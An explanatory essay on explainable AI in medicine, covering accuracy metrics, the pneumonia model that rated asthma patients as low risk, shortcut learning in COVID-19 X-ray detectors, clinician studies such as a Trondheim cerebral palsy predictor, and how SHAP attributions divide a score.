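# Explainable AI in medicine: meaningful explanations, unknown conditions and stated limits

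## What an explanation of medical AI is, and three needs that accuracy leaves unmet

Explainable AI is research that tries to make an AI system's outputs understandable to the people who rely on them. The name dates from 2004 and became common after 2017, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, began funding a programme under that name. In medicine, these systems mostly estimate something about a patient, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether someone on a ward is about to deteriorate. In *Explainable AI* (2024), Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues asked clinicians, developers and theorists what an explanation of such a system is. They came to define it, roughly, as a tool that helps a particular user see how the model works, what it is for and why it gave this output.

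Clinicians use AI more than they trust it. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. According to its press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), 49% use AI at work, up 23 percentage points from 2024, and 60% lack confidence in its governance and oversight. The newspaper Business Standard reports that 37% of respondents to the same survey call AI tools trustworthy; the share is 19% in the United States and 54% in Japan. Still, half of the respondents think AI is improving patient care today.

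Elsevier sells decision-support products, so it has an interest in how clinicians see the market. Its survey also covers AI of every kind. According to Elsevier's report page, *Clinician of the Future 2026*, 56% of those who use AI turn frequently or always to generalist tools, against 34% for tools made for clinical work. The 37% therefore reflects opinions of ChatGPT as much as opinions of any tumour model. Among the things that would give respondents confidence, transparency (61%) came slightly behind ease of use (64%), so they did not single out explanation as the remedy.

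### What the accuracy figures measure

A predictive model learns from records in which the answer is already known. For example, ADNEX estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used the records of 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012. Each record pairs what doctors knew before the operation (the inputs) with what the tumour turned out to be (the label). Training starts with a formula that contains adjustable numbers, compares its estimates with the labels, and changes the numbers until the two agree as closely as the formula allows. A neural network may have millions of these numbers. Nobody has to supply a medical reason, so the model can use any pattern in the inputs that goes with the label, whether or not it has to do with the disease.

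The patients used to develop a model are a poor test of it, because the model was fitted to them. External validation means testing the model on patients from another place or period. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through such a test of the ADNEX model on 894 women from 2015 to 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

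ADNEX gives a probability, but a surgeon has to choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation, so someone must set a threshold. At the commonly recommended 10%, the model flagged 578 women. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Among the 316 women below the threshold, 20 had cancer. Two figures follow:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
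- *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.

A higher threshold would raise the second figure and lower the first. Choosing the threshold is a medical decision, because a threshold of 10% means that surgeons accept up to nine needlessly extensive operations for every cancer they treat properly.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. Because the AUROC depends only on rank order, Van Calster and colleagues show that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for surgery.

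Checking a model's calibration reveals that sort of error. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. ADNEX did less well on this measure. The 894 women had 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied, so a surgeon who relied on those probabilities would have underestimated the danger. Van Calster and colleagues add that even good ranking and good calibration together do not show that anyone should use a model. That decision also requires weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a needless intervention.

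### One alarm

Suppose a hospital has a warning system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that 2% of patients have the condition it looks for. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition and the system flags 18 of them. The other 980 do not have it, and the system flags 98 of those as well. That makes 116 alarms, of which 18 are right. The share of alarms that are right is the positive predictive value:

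PPV = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

The 2% is realistic because about that share of patients on general wards deteriorate each day, according to *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015). The C-statistic is another name for the AUROC. The paper compares two illustrative warning scores. The one with the higher AUROC, 0.93, catches 85% of the patients who deteriorate, but only one in nine of its alarms is true at the threshold examined. The other has an AUROC of 0.88 and catches 70%, but about one in three of its alarms is true. A hospital that chose by AUROC alone would get the score with more false alarms without knowing about this trade-off.

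A system with a low predictive value can still be useful. If an alarm means that a patient's risk is 16% rather than 2%, the ward has learned something, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues think false alarms are tolerable where the check is brief and the event may be fatal. But people take the alarm as much stronger evidence than it is. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 hospital physicians a series of diagnostic problems, each stating the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. 80% of them got the predictive value wrong on the prostate cancer problem, and 93% did on a coronavirus problem. The sample is small. The questions also used percentages, which people find harder than counts of patients, though a software vendor's brochure is likely to use percentages too.

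A physician who does the sum correctly still does not know whether the alarm on the screen is one of the 18 true alarms or one of the 98 false ones. If the physician could see that it rests mainly on a blood pressure reading taken while the cuff was slipping off, they could answer that question within a minute. The basic case for explanation at the bedside is that it helps physicians judge individual alarms in this way.

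### Kinds of explanation

Interpretable models, such as a short decision tree or a regression formula with a few weighted terms, are simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. A person cannot follow how a black-box model, such as a large neural network, gets from input to output, so developers use a second method to produce a post-hoc explanation after the model has run. Often this is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for the output.

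Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, judge that reading a model directly is generally more accurate than approximating it from outside. They also think that neural networks outperform the older, readable methods on many tasks, so developers would have to trade performance against clarity. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others deny that this trade-off exists and attribute the apparent gap to poorly built readable models. Whether it exists probably depends on the task. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, point out that even a decision tree can be too complex for a doctor to follow once it has enough variables.

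An explanation may be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single output. A ranking of the inputs that matter most across all patients is global, while a list of what drove one patient's score is local. Amann and colleagues compare this with a laboratory test, where doctors know which chemical reactions the test depends on but cannot explain why one patient's sample gave the value it did. Local explanations are often available for AI, so clinicians may be able to learn more about why a model gave a result than why a blood test did, though how much more depends on whether the explanation is true.

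An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, but it can be convincing without being faithful. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that identified high-risk patients from their X-rays very well, until researchers tried it elsewhere and its performance dropped sharply. At Mount Sinai, one particular machine had taken the images of the high-risk intensive care patients, and the model had learned to recognise that machine. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the disease, is called a shortcut. If one explanation of the model's output highlighted a plausible shadow on the lung and another highlighted traces left by the scanner, a radiologist would find the first persuasive and the second absurd. Yet only the second would be faithful and reveal that the model was relying on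 the scanner.

This matters because people tend to follow a system's advice even when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance or automation bias. A doctor is less likely to doubt a score that comes with a sensible-looking reason than a bare score. If that reason is invented, the doctor is worse off than with no explanation.

Whether an explanation is good also depends on who wants it. A developer checking a model for shortcuts can cope with highly technical output. A regulator needs to trace how the makers trained and tested the model. A patient who wants to contest a decision needs to know what part the AI played and what personal data it used. The discussion below puts clinicians first, partly because patients mostly depend on their doctors to explain these tools, as Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues observe, and doctors cannot explain what they have not understood.

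### The three needs

Kyrimi and colleagues say that healthcare needs more from AI than high predictive performance. They name three unmet needs: explanations in clinically meaningful terms, a way to cope with unknown medical conditions, and transparency about a system's limitations. They assert this in their discussion and did not derive it from their survey of experts, so it is best treated as a claim to test against cases.

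The first need concerns the vocabulary of an explanation as much as access to it. For the ward alarm, a feature attribution might report that "variable 14" contributed 0.31 to the score. That may be faithful to the model, but it doesn't help the nurse decide whether to wake the registrar. "Breathing rate up from 16 to 26 since midnight, on twice the oxygen" could rest on the same calculation, and it gives her something to check. In surveys that Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues review, physicians asked for the clinically relevant features behind an output, what the output implies for their patient, and some measure of uncertainty for when the model falls short.

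Unknown conditions are a different kind of problem, because none of the model's possible answers is correct. Consider a classifier that has learned only two labels, nevus (an ordinary mole) and melanoma. If it is shown a fungal infection, it will divide its probability between those two labels, perhaps 95 to 5, and the result will look like any other confident result. Its AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, since every photograph in the test set was of a nevus or a melanoma. A puzzled dermatologist can say so and send the patient to a colleague, but a model can't flag the case as unfamiliar unless its makers have built in a way to detect inputs unlike its training data. The Mount Sinai failure is related but distinct, because what was unfamiliar there was the machine, not necessarily the disease.

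As for limits, Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues describe a real classifier of moles and melanomas that performed excellently as long as the pictures were of good quality. A doctor who knows this can disregard the output when the picture is poor, and would gain nothing more from an explanation of the mathematics. They also describe a tool that looks for signs of malignancy in ovarian cysts from images alone. It may take no account of age, menopausal status or family history. A gynaecologist would consider all three, and may assume that the system has too unless someone tells her otherwise.

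This third need bears on the most common objection to explainable AI, which is that a well-validated model needs no explaining. Doctors used general anaesthesia for many years without knowing exactly how it removes consciousness, and they prescribe common antidepressants today with a similar gap in understanding. This shows that doctors can work safely without a full account of a treatment's mechanism. But anaesthetists know the risks and effects of the drugs they give, while a hospital that installs a model because of its AUROC may know much less about the model. The comparison is therefore a reason to demand a plain statement of a model's limits rather than a complete account of its inner workings. Kyrimi and colleagues ask only for a glimpse into the model's reasoning, in addition to validation.

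From the three needs they infer the importance of explainability, of transparency and of interaction between practitioners and AI systems. They do not spell out how the needs lead to interaction, and the inference is stronger for some needs than for others. A clinician who gets a reason in medical terms will often have a further question, such as why the system favours this diagnosis over the obvious alternative, and a fixed display cannot cover every such question. When the system cannot handle an unknown condition, somebody has to take over the case, which implies some exchange between that person and the system. A statement of limits requires the least interaction, since much of it could go on a printed label that staff read once before the system is switched on, though a label cannot warn a doctor that the photograph she has just taken is too dark.

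## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to work out which patients with pneumonia could safely be treated at home with antibiotics, since hospital care is expensive and most patients recover. They built several models to identify patients with very little chance of dying. One model contained the rule that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The rule fitted the records, but using it to decide who could stay at home would have been dangerous.

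*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes data on 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. The data include 46 findings for each patient, including age, breathing rate, blood tests, chest X-ray results and other illnesses such as asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The team trained eight models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

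Since the aim was to find people who could go home, the main test was how many patients had died among those each model rated safest, rather than the AUROC. The team had each model select the safest 10% of patients, then 20%, and so on up to 60%. When the models selected about 30%, fewer than 1.5% of the chosen patients had died, regardless of the model. At every level, the death rates for the eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The neural network and logistic regression, a much older method that adds up weighted findings, were both among the best. Cooper and colleagues estimated that it would take at least 27,000 patients to reliably distinguish logistic regression from any of the other models. The models differed far more in size. The neural network had about 600 adjustable numbers, and the smallest model had ten.

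Another of the eight models was a list of rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how one program searched the records for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5, predict low risk", and a second program selected the most useful ones. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than 1% among patients rated low risk. The most accurate set of rules missed this target. It classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but it rated nearly all of them low risk, including 422 who died. A set that met the target classified only 45% correctly, because it rated many survivors high risk as a precaution.

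Neither of these papers mentions the asthma rule. Rich Caruana, a member of the original project, described it two decades later with new co-authors in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). According to that paper, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. This explanation is plausible and comes from a member of the project, but the paper gives no treatment records to support it. The pattern itself is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a new model on data from the same 14,199 patients.

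The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The rule program had picked up the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too. The researchers knew ways to fix that fault, such as leaving asthma out of the data. But they had found it only because a different method produced readable rules, and they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home.

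On the data that Cooper and colleagues describe, giving up the neural network as a precaution sacrificed very little predictive performance. The loss was considerable on another pneumonia dataset, where the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77.

### Why the test patients could not reveal the fault

The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so they had received the same care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if they go to intensive care and 25% would die at home. The records contain only the 5% death rate. A model that predicts a 5% risk for these patients will therefore look perfectly calibrated on the test set and score much better than one that predicts 25%, even though it would be more dangerous to use when deciding who can go home.

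All eight models estimated the chance that a patient dies given the usual hospital care. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the chance that the patient dies without that care. Cooper and colleagues were aware of the difference, and state that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That is probably true of a healthy 25-year-old, but it is false for asthma patients if their risk is low because of hospital care.

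External validation would not have helped much. If the new hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care, the rule would have held there too. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would provide the ideal data, but Cooper and colleagues rule this out as unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They planned instead to use records of both patients treated at home and patients treated in hospital. These would have helped only partly, since doctors presumably send home the asthma patients who look least ill.

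### A model that doctors can read and edit

The model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the old data is a generalised additive model. It has this form:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₆(last finding) + a few terms for pairs of findings

Log-odds express a probability *p* as ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). They can take any value, so a model can add contributions and convert the total back to a probability with *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)).

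Each *f* is a curve for one finding and can take whatever shape fits the data, whereas basic logistic regression allows only straight lines. The age curve is flat up to 50, rises slowly until about 66 and then climbs steeply until about 90. After fitting the single curves, the method looks for pairs of findings that explain some of the remaining error. Here it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One pair combines age with cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest are at the highest risk, while among the others risk rises with age.

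That makes 56 terms, each of which fits on a small graph. The prediction is just their sum, so the 56 graphs show everything the model does, and there is no separate explanation that might misrepresent it.

Take an invented patient, an older woman with asthma whose other findings contribute nothing. The constant is −2.2, which on its own corresponds to a risk of 10%. Her age adds 0.7 and her asthma takes away 0.4:

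−2.2 + 0.7 − 0.4 = −1.9, which gives a risk of 13%

If a doctor who distrusts the asthma term sets it to zero, the result is:

−2.2 + 0.7 = −1.5, which gives a risk of 18%

Caruana and colleagues also suggest that an expert could redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. With +0.4 in place of −0.4, this patient's risk would be 25%.

The edit takes a minute and corrects the asthma term for every future patient. But the records don't show what happens to patients like her at home, so neither 18% nor 25% is a measurement, and the new number is only as reliable as the judgement of the person who chose it. Even the cautious-looking choice of setting the term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, although Caruana and colleagues believe that asthma patients are at much higher risk outside hospital.

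Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model would be riskier than editing the graph. Other findings, such as wheezing, tend to occur with asthma, and part of the same misleading effect could shift to them in the new model. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves can change this way whenever someone adds or removes a finding.

The graphs also revealed problems that went unnoticed in the 1990s project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate showed no patients between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the database had stored every normal heart rate as zero, the same code it used for a missing one.

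However, people reading a model's graphs mostly notice effects that contradict what they know, so they can spot an effect that points in the wrong direction but easily miss one that is merely too small. Suppose heart failure would add 1.0 to the log-odds of death for a patient at home, but good hospital care has reduced this to 0.4 in the records. The graph still shows heart failure raising the risk, as doctors expect, so nobody corrects it. The model then underestimates the danger of sending these patients home, for the same reason as with asthma.

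Did the readable model predict less well? Caruana and colleagues compared it with other methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
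| Boosted trees (each corrects the errors of the last) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single findings only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs performed best on one task and nearly matched the best model on the other. The comparison didn't include a neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, claims that the additive model matched the best networks from the 1990s on the pneumonia data. These results are evidence against a large trade-off between clarity and performance in 2015 on records made up of named clinical findings, though they come from a team testing its own method. They don't show how additive models compare with the strongest methods of 2026.

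The readmission task also shows that models become harder to read as they grow. That model had more than 4,000 terms, and no hospital will check 4,000 graphs. Caruana and colleagues instead show the few terms that contributed most to a given patient's prediction. For one patient at very high risk, these included 19 admissions in the previous 12 months. This helps a doctor judge that prediction, but a fault like the asthma rule could go unnoticed for years in a term that is rarely among the top contributors.

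### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

The additive approach does not work for images, because a curve for each pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained neural networks to recognise the disease on chest X-rays and reported very good results. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built detectors in the same way to find out what the detectors relied on.

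The disease was new and images were scarce, so the groups had collected X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, using 408 COVID-19 images that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. In such a collection, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly, so a network can score well by recognising where an image came from, much as the Mount Sinai model did by recognising the X-ray machine.

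The detectors did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the region of Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the drop. It also occurred with simpler models, and when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. They then trained detectors on the Spanish images, where patients with and without the disease came from the same region. They expected these detectors to do better elsewhere, but these also did badly on outside images.

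To find the shortcuts, the team first used heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. A heat map shows which areas a network is sensitive to, but not how it uses them, so the team also trained a generative adversarial network to alter X-rays from patients without COVID-19 until they resembled those in the COVID-19 collection. This second network made the lungs cloudier, a real sign of the disease, but it often changed the side markers as well.

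Finally, they swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative image. The marker typical of the COVID-19 collection raised the detectors' estimated odds of COVID-19, and the swap had a larger effect than exchanging random patches of the same size. This is the most convincing part of the study because they changed the suspected cause and measured the result.

Testing in new hospitals revealed much but not all of the problem. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both the team's first collection and the Spanish one, so a detector could exploit position in either. Networks can also tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, wherever it was taken. If more men than women in a region have COVID-19, a detector can gain accuracy by guessing from sex and still pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their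 detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease.

Such detectors probably harmed few patients. In a 2021 news article from the Allen School, the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, DeGrave says that doctors probably used them rarely or never, since they normally relied on a laboratory test. Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study, found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. More data of the same kind may not help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which presents software for finding such problems before training.

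### Is validation enough?

Caruana concludes that accuracy can never be enough. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) argues that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUROC of 0.95, would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

The philosopher Sune Holm defines the two opposing positions in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023). The Validation View holds that clinicians may rely on a black-box system if it has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. The Explanation View holds that they must also have an explanation of why the system produced its output. Supporters of the Validation View, among whom Holm cites the philosopher Alex John London, compare black-box systems to drugs that randomised trials have shown to work even though their mechanism is unknown.

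The pneumonia case is weaker evidence against the Validation View than it seems. In a drug trial, researchers give the treatment to some patients but not others and compare the outcomes. Neither the pneumonia models nor the COVID-19 detectors had passed a test like that. They had only made accurate predictions about patients whose treatment was already over. Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial in which randomly chosen clinicians would have the model's advice and others would not. If the clinicians with the advice sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well as the others, that would be good evidence for using the model.

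Such a trial could still miss the asthma fault. If each group had 1,000 patients, 40 of them with asthma, and the model led doctors to send 20 of the 40 home instead of to intensive care, the invented death rates used earlier, 5% and 25%, would mean four extra deaths. But about 110 patients would die in each group anyway, and the two totals would differ by ten or more about half the time by chance. The researchers would need a reason to look at asthma patients separately, and even then they could learn little from only 40. Doctors in the trial might also overrule the model because they know asthma is dangerous. The model would then pass the trial because of their vigilance, which might fade once they came to trust it.

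A trial also exposes its participants to any faults in the model. The pneumonia project rejected the neural networks for this reason, before any trial. Inspecting a model beforehand takes little effort and may save some of those four lives, so the Validation View is wrong if it implies that inspection adds nothing to a good trial.

However, a trial can catch problems that reading cannot. If the model underestimates heart failure in the way described above, and heart failure is common, a trial may detect the extra deaths. It also shows whether doctors follow the model's advice. Whether a trial exposes a shortcut depends on where it takes place. A COVID-19 detector that relies on side markers might do well in a trial at the hospital that supplied its training images and fail at the next one. A drug is chemically the same in every hospital, which is one reason why the comparison with drugs makes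 AI systems look better than they are.

Holm defends the Explanation View by appealing to shared decision-making rather than hidden faults. Doctors and patients are supposed to make many decisions together, and for that they need reasons they can discuss. Holm borrows the example of a black-box system that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts to treat her cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it ranks this treatment above a less drastic one. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for decisions that doctors and patients do not have to make together.

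Critics reply that post-hoc explanations may not be faithful. Holm answers that scientists also explain things with simplified models that are not exactly true, such as the ideal gas law. This is a fair defence of simplification in general, but physicists have tested how far the gas law departs from real gases, and Holm concedes that explanation methods still have to meet that standard.

In the breast cancer example, even a perfectly faithful explanation would only show which facts about the patient affected the ranking, such as her age or the size of the tumour. Caruana and colleagues stress that the terms of their readable model describe correlations, not causes. The patient wants to know why the larger operation would be better for her, and that answer has to come from medical evidence about the operation. An explanation of the output can still help her doctor check that the system used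 the right facts.

The demand for reasons is easier to meet in the emergency department. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient with pneumonia doesn't need to see all 56 graphs. If the screen shows that asthma has lowered the patient's risk score, the doctor knows enough to disregard the score and admit the patient.

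## The infant cerebral palsy predictor and what clinicians asked of it

The pneumonia models worked from findings that doctors have names for, such as asthma, but a model that works from video has no such findings to show. A team in Trondheim, Norway, had this problem with a model that estimates the risk that an infant has cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement, from a three-minute video of the infant moving. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed the team for 18 months while it tried to find out what explanation the clinicians needed (*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, 2026).

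Clinicians at St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim screen for cerebral palsy in infants who had complications before or during birth. Nine out of ten turn out not to have it, but specialists can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two. An earlier answer would spare most parents a long wait and let treatment begin in the first six months, while the brain is still very adaptable. With no known biomarker, specialists judge how the child moves, which one of them described as a "gut feeling". The model learned the task from 557 videos collected over 17 years.

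The developers first tried post-hoc explanation methods, which didn't satisfy the clinicians. They then asked what the clinicians would need to trust the model. The clinicians couldn't say, even when the team showed them mock-ups, because they had little experience of AI and were focused on their patients. So the team decided to show them predictions without explanations and see what questions they asked. The head of the clinic allowed a test on ten infants, and the team recruited nine. Three clinicians took part, and they saw each prediction only after they had decided on the child's further care.

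### Nine infants

For infant 1 the model gave a risk of 1%. The clinicians had reached the same conclusion, shrugged, and asked nothing.

The model also gave infant 2 a risk of 1%, but this time the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs and planned to see the child again in three months. The certainty of the prediction bothered Hanne, the specialist who had examined the child. She asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out if they were "thinking alike".

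The developers spent three days observing the clinicians to understand how they compared judgements. One clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video, but her two colleagues didn't. She played the same ten seconds three times, pointing at the screen and saying almost nothing, until both of them saw the signs too. The developers guessed that the model could help clinicians compare judgements in the same way if it highlighted the right seconds of a video.

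They therefore made a graph of the model's risk estimate for each five-second stretch of the video, and had it ready for infant 3. The clinicians were confident that this child was healthy, and the model gave a risk of 8%. Hanne wondered why the risk wasn't 0 or 1%. The graph stayed low until the very end, so she and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist and the position of a foot. They explained that a clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but without other signs it is usually a coincidence.

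For infants 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the clinicians and the model again differed only slightly. For infant 8, the model gave a risk of 76%, but the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and rated the child's movements on a standard scale, and the score was poor. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

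The developers had assumed, without checking, that clinicians would want technical detail about the model's inner workings, and were surprised when they didn't ask for any. Several admitted in interviews that they wanted this detail themselves, because they felt responsible for the predictions and wanted to know which patterns the model had found. The team's software developer concluded that "it is just the output" that had convinced the clinicians, not explainable AI.

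This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Hanne did ask for an explanation, and a graph showing which seconds raised the risk is a simple local explanation. The test also didn't compare the graph with a heat map or any other method. A more cautious reading is that the graph worked because it led the specialists to a few seconds of an infant moving, which they already knew how to judge.

The graph shows when the estimate rose, but not why. The clinicians themselves attributed the rise to the clenched fist, but the model may have reacted to something else in those seconds, such as a shadow. Sporsem and colleagues warn that users may project their own reasoning onto a system and then trust it too much, or assume that they have missed something when it disagrees with them. Hanne's reaction to infant 8 fits the second risk.

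It is also unclear whether the clinicians were right to trust the model. Sporsem and colleagues don't report which of the nine infants turned out to have cerebral palsy. Since nine in ten children in the programme don't have it, a model that always output 1% would have matched the clinicians' assessments most of the time. Two of the paper's authors were also among the people studied, and the hospital, the university and one of those two authors may profit if the system is sold. The case is good evidence about how to discover what users need, but it only weakly supports conclusions about whether meeting that need improves care.

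Sporsem and colleagues interpret the case with an idea from the computer scientist Tim Miller, who argues that decision-support systems should give evidence for and against several possibilities and leave the judgement to the user, rather than recommend one answer and defend it. For a suspicious patch of skin, such a system would rule out the unlikely diagnoses and list the evidence for and against each of the others. The Trondheim graph only partly follows this approach, since it still gives one overall number. Using it also takes extra time because clinicians have to rewatch parts of the video, which will disappoint hospitals that buy AI to work faster.

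### What clinicians elsewhere asked for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) had more success with direct questions in *What Clinicians Want*. They interviewed six intensive care clinicians and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto for 45 to 60 minutes each. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they weren't worried about, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a patient who looked well but whom the system ranked as high risk.

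The clinicians wanted to know which of the patient's findings had driven the prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how those findings had changed over time, how certain the prediction was, and what the model had not taken into account, such as part of the patient's history. They were willing to accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short. They wanted these explanations partly because they have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients.

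The clinicians also turned down examples of similar patients. They thought these might help with a diagnosis, but that there is no time to study them in intensive care or an emergency department. Even a faithful explanation can be useless to them. For example, telling doctors that age raised the score takes up screen space without helping them if they would do the same for a patient of any age.

The clinicians in Toronto could say what they wanted when those in Trondheim couldn't, partly because the Toronto interviewers chose people who already knew about clinical AI and gave them a concrete scenario. The clinicians' work also differs. An intensive care doctor reasons largely from named measurements, such as blood pressure, and can ask to see the ones that mattered, while a specialist who relies on a gut feeling about movement has no such list of measurements.

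The Trondheim developers' mistake seems to be common. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their normal work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support when a system is uncertain or wrong, a problem that on-screen explanations cannot fix.

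Clinicians often say that their trust depends more on other things than on explanation. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and gave 41 a questionnaire. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, but participants consistently asked for explanations too. The cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* all thought explanations made a tool more valuable, but said that trust grows with experience of the system. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, which covers patients with several long-term conditions, 9 of 20 clinicians said they would be more confident in a recommendation if the tool explained its rationale, and 16 of 20 insisted on a simple interface that works with their existing records.

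### How an attribution divides up a score

Developers usually use feature attribution to explain which findings drove a prediction. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. Each partner gets the average of what they add across every order in which the partners could have joined.

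Suppose a model estimates the risk that a ward patient will deteriorate from two inputs: the patient's age and the level of lactate in the blood, which often rises when tissues are short of oxygen. For one patient, the estimates are:

| Inputs the model receives | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Lactate only | 25% |
| Age only | 15% |
| Both | 40% |

The two inputs together add 30 percentage points to the base risk of 10%. There are two orders in which to add them:

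- Lactate first: lactate adds 15 points (10 to 25), then age adds 15 (25 to 40).
- Age first: age adds 5 points (10 to 15), then lactate adds 25 (15 to 40).

The averages are the Shapley values:

lactate = (15 + 25) / 2 = 20 points

age = (15 + 5) / 2 = 10 points

The contributions of lactate (+20) and age (+10) add up to the 30 points that needed explaining. On their own, lactate would add 15 points and age 5. The other 10 come from the combination, perhaps because high lactate raises the predicted risk more in older patients. The Shapley rule gives half of those 10 points to each input, so a doctor who sees "lactate +20, age +10" can't tell that there was a combined effect.

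Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software substitutes values from other patients, and the result depends on which patients it uses. The number of input combinations also doubles with each added input. A model with 55 inputs has about 36 quadrillion combinations, so the software usually has to estimate the result or use a shortcut that suits the type of model.

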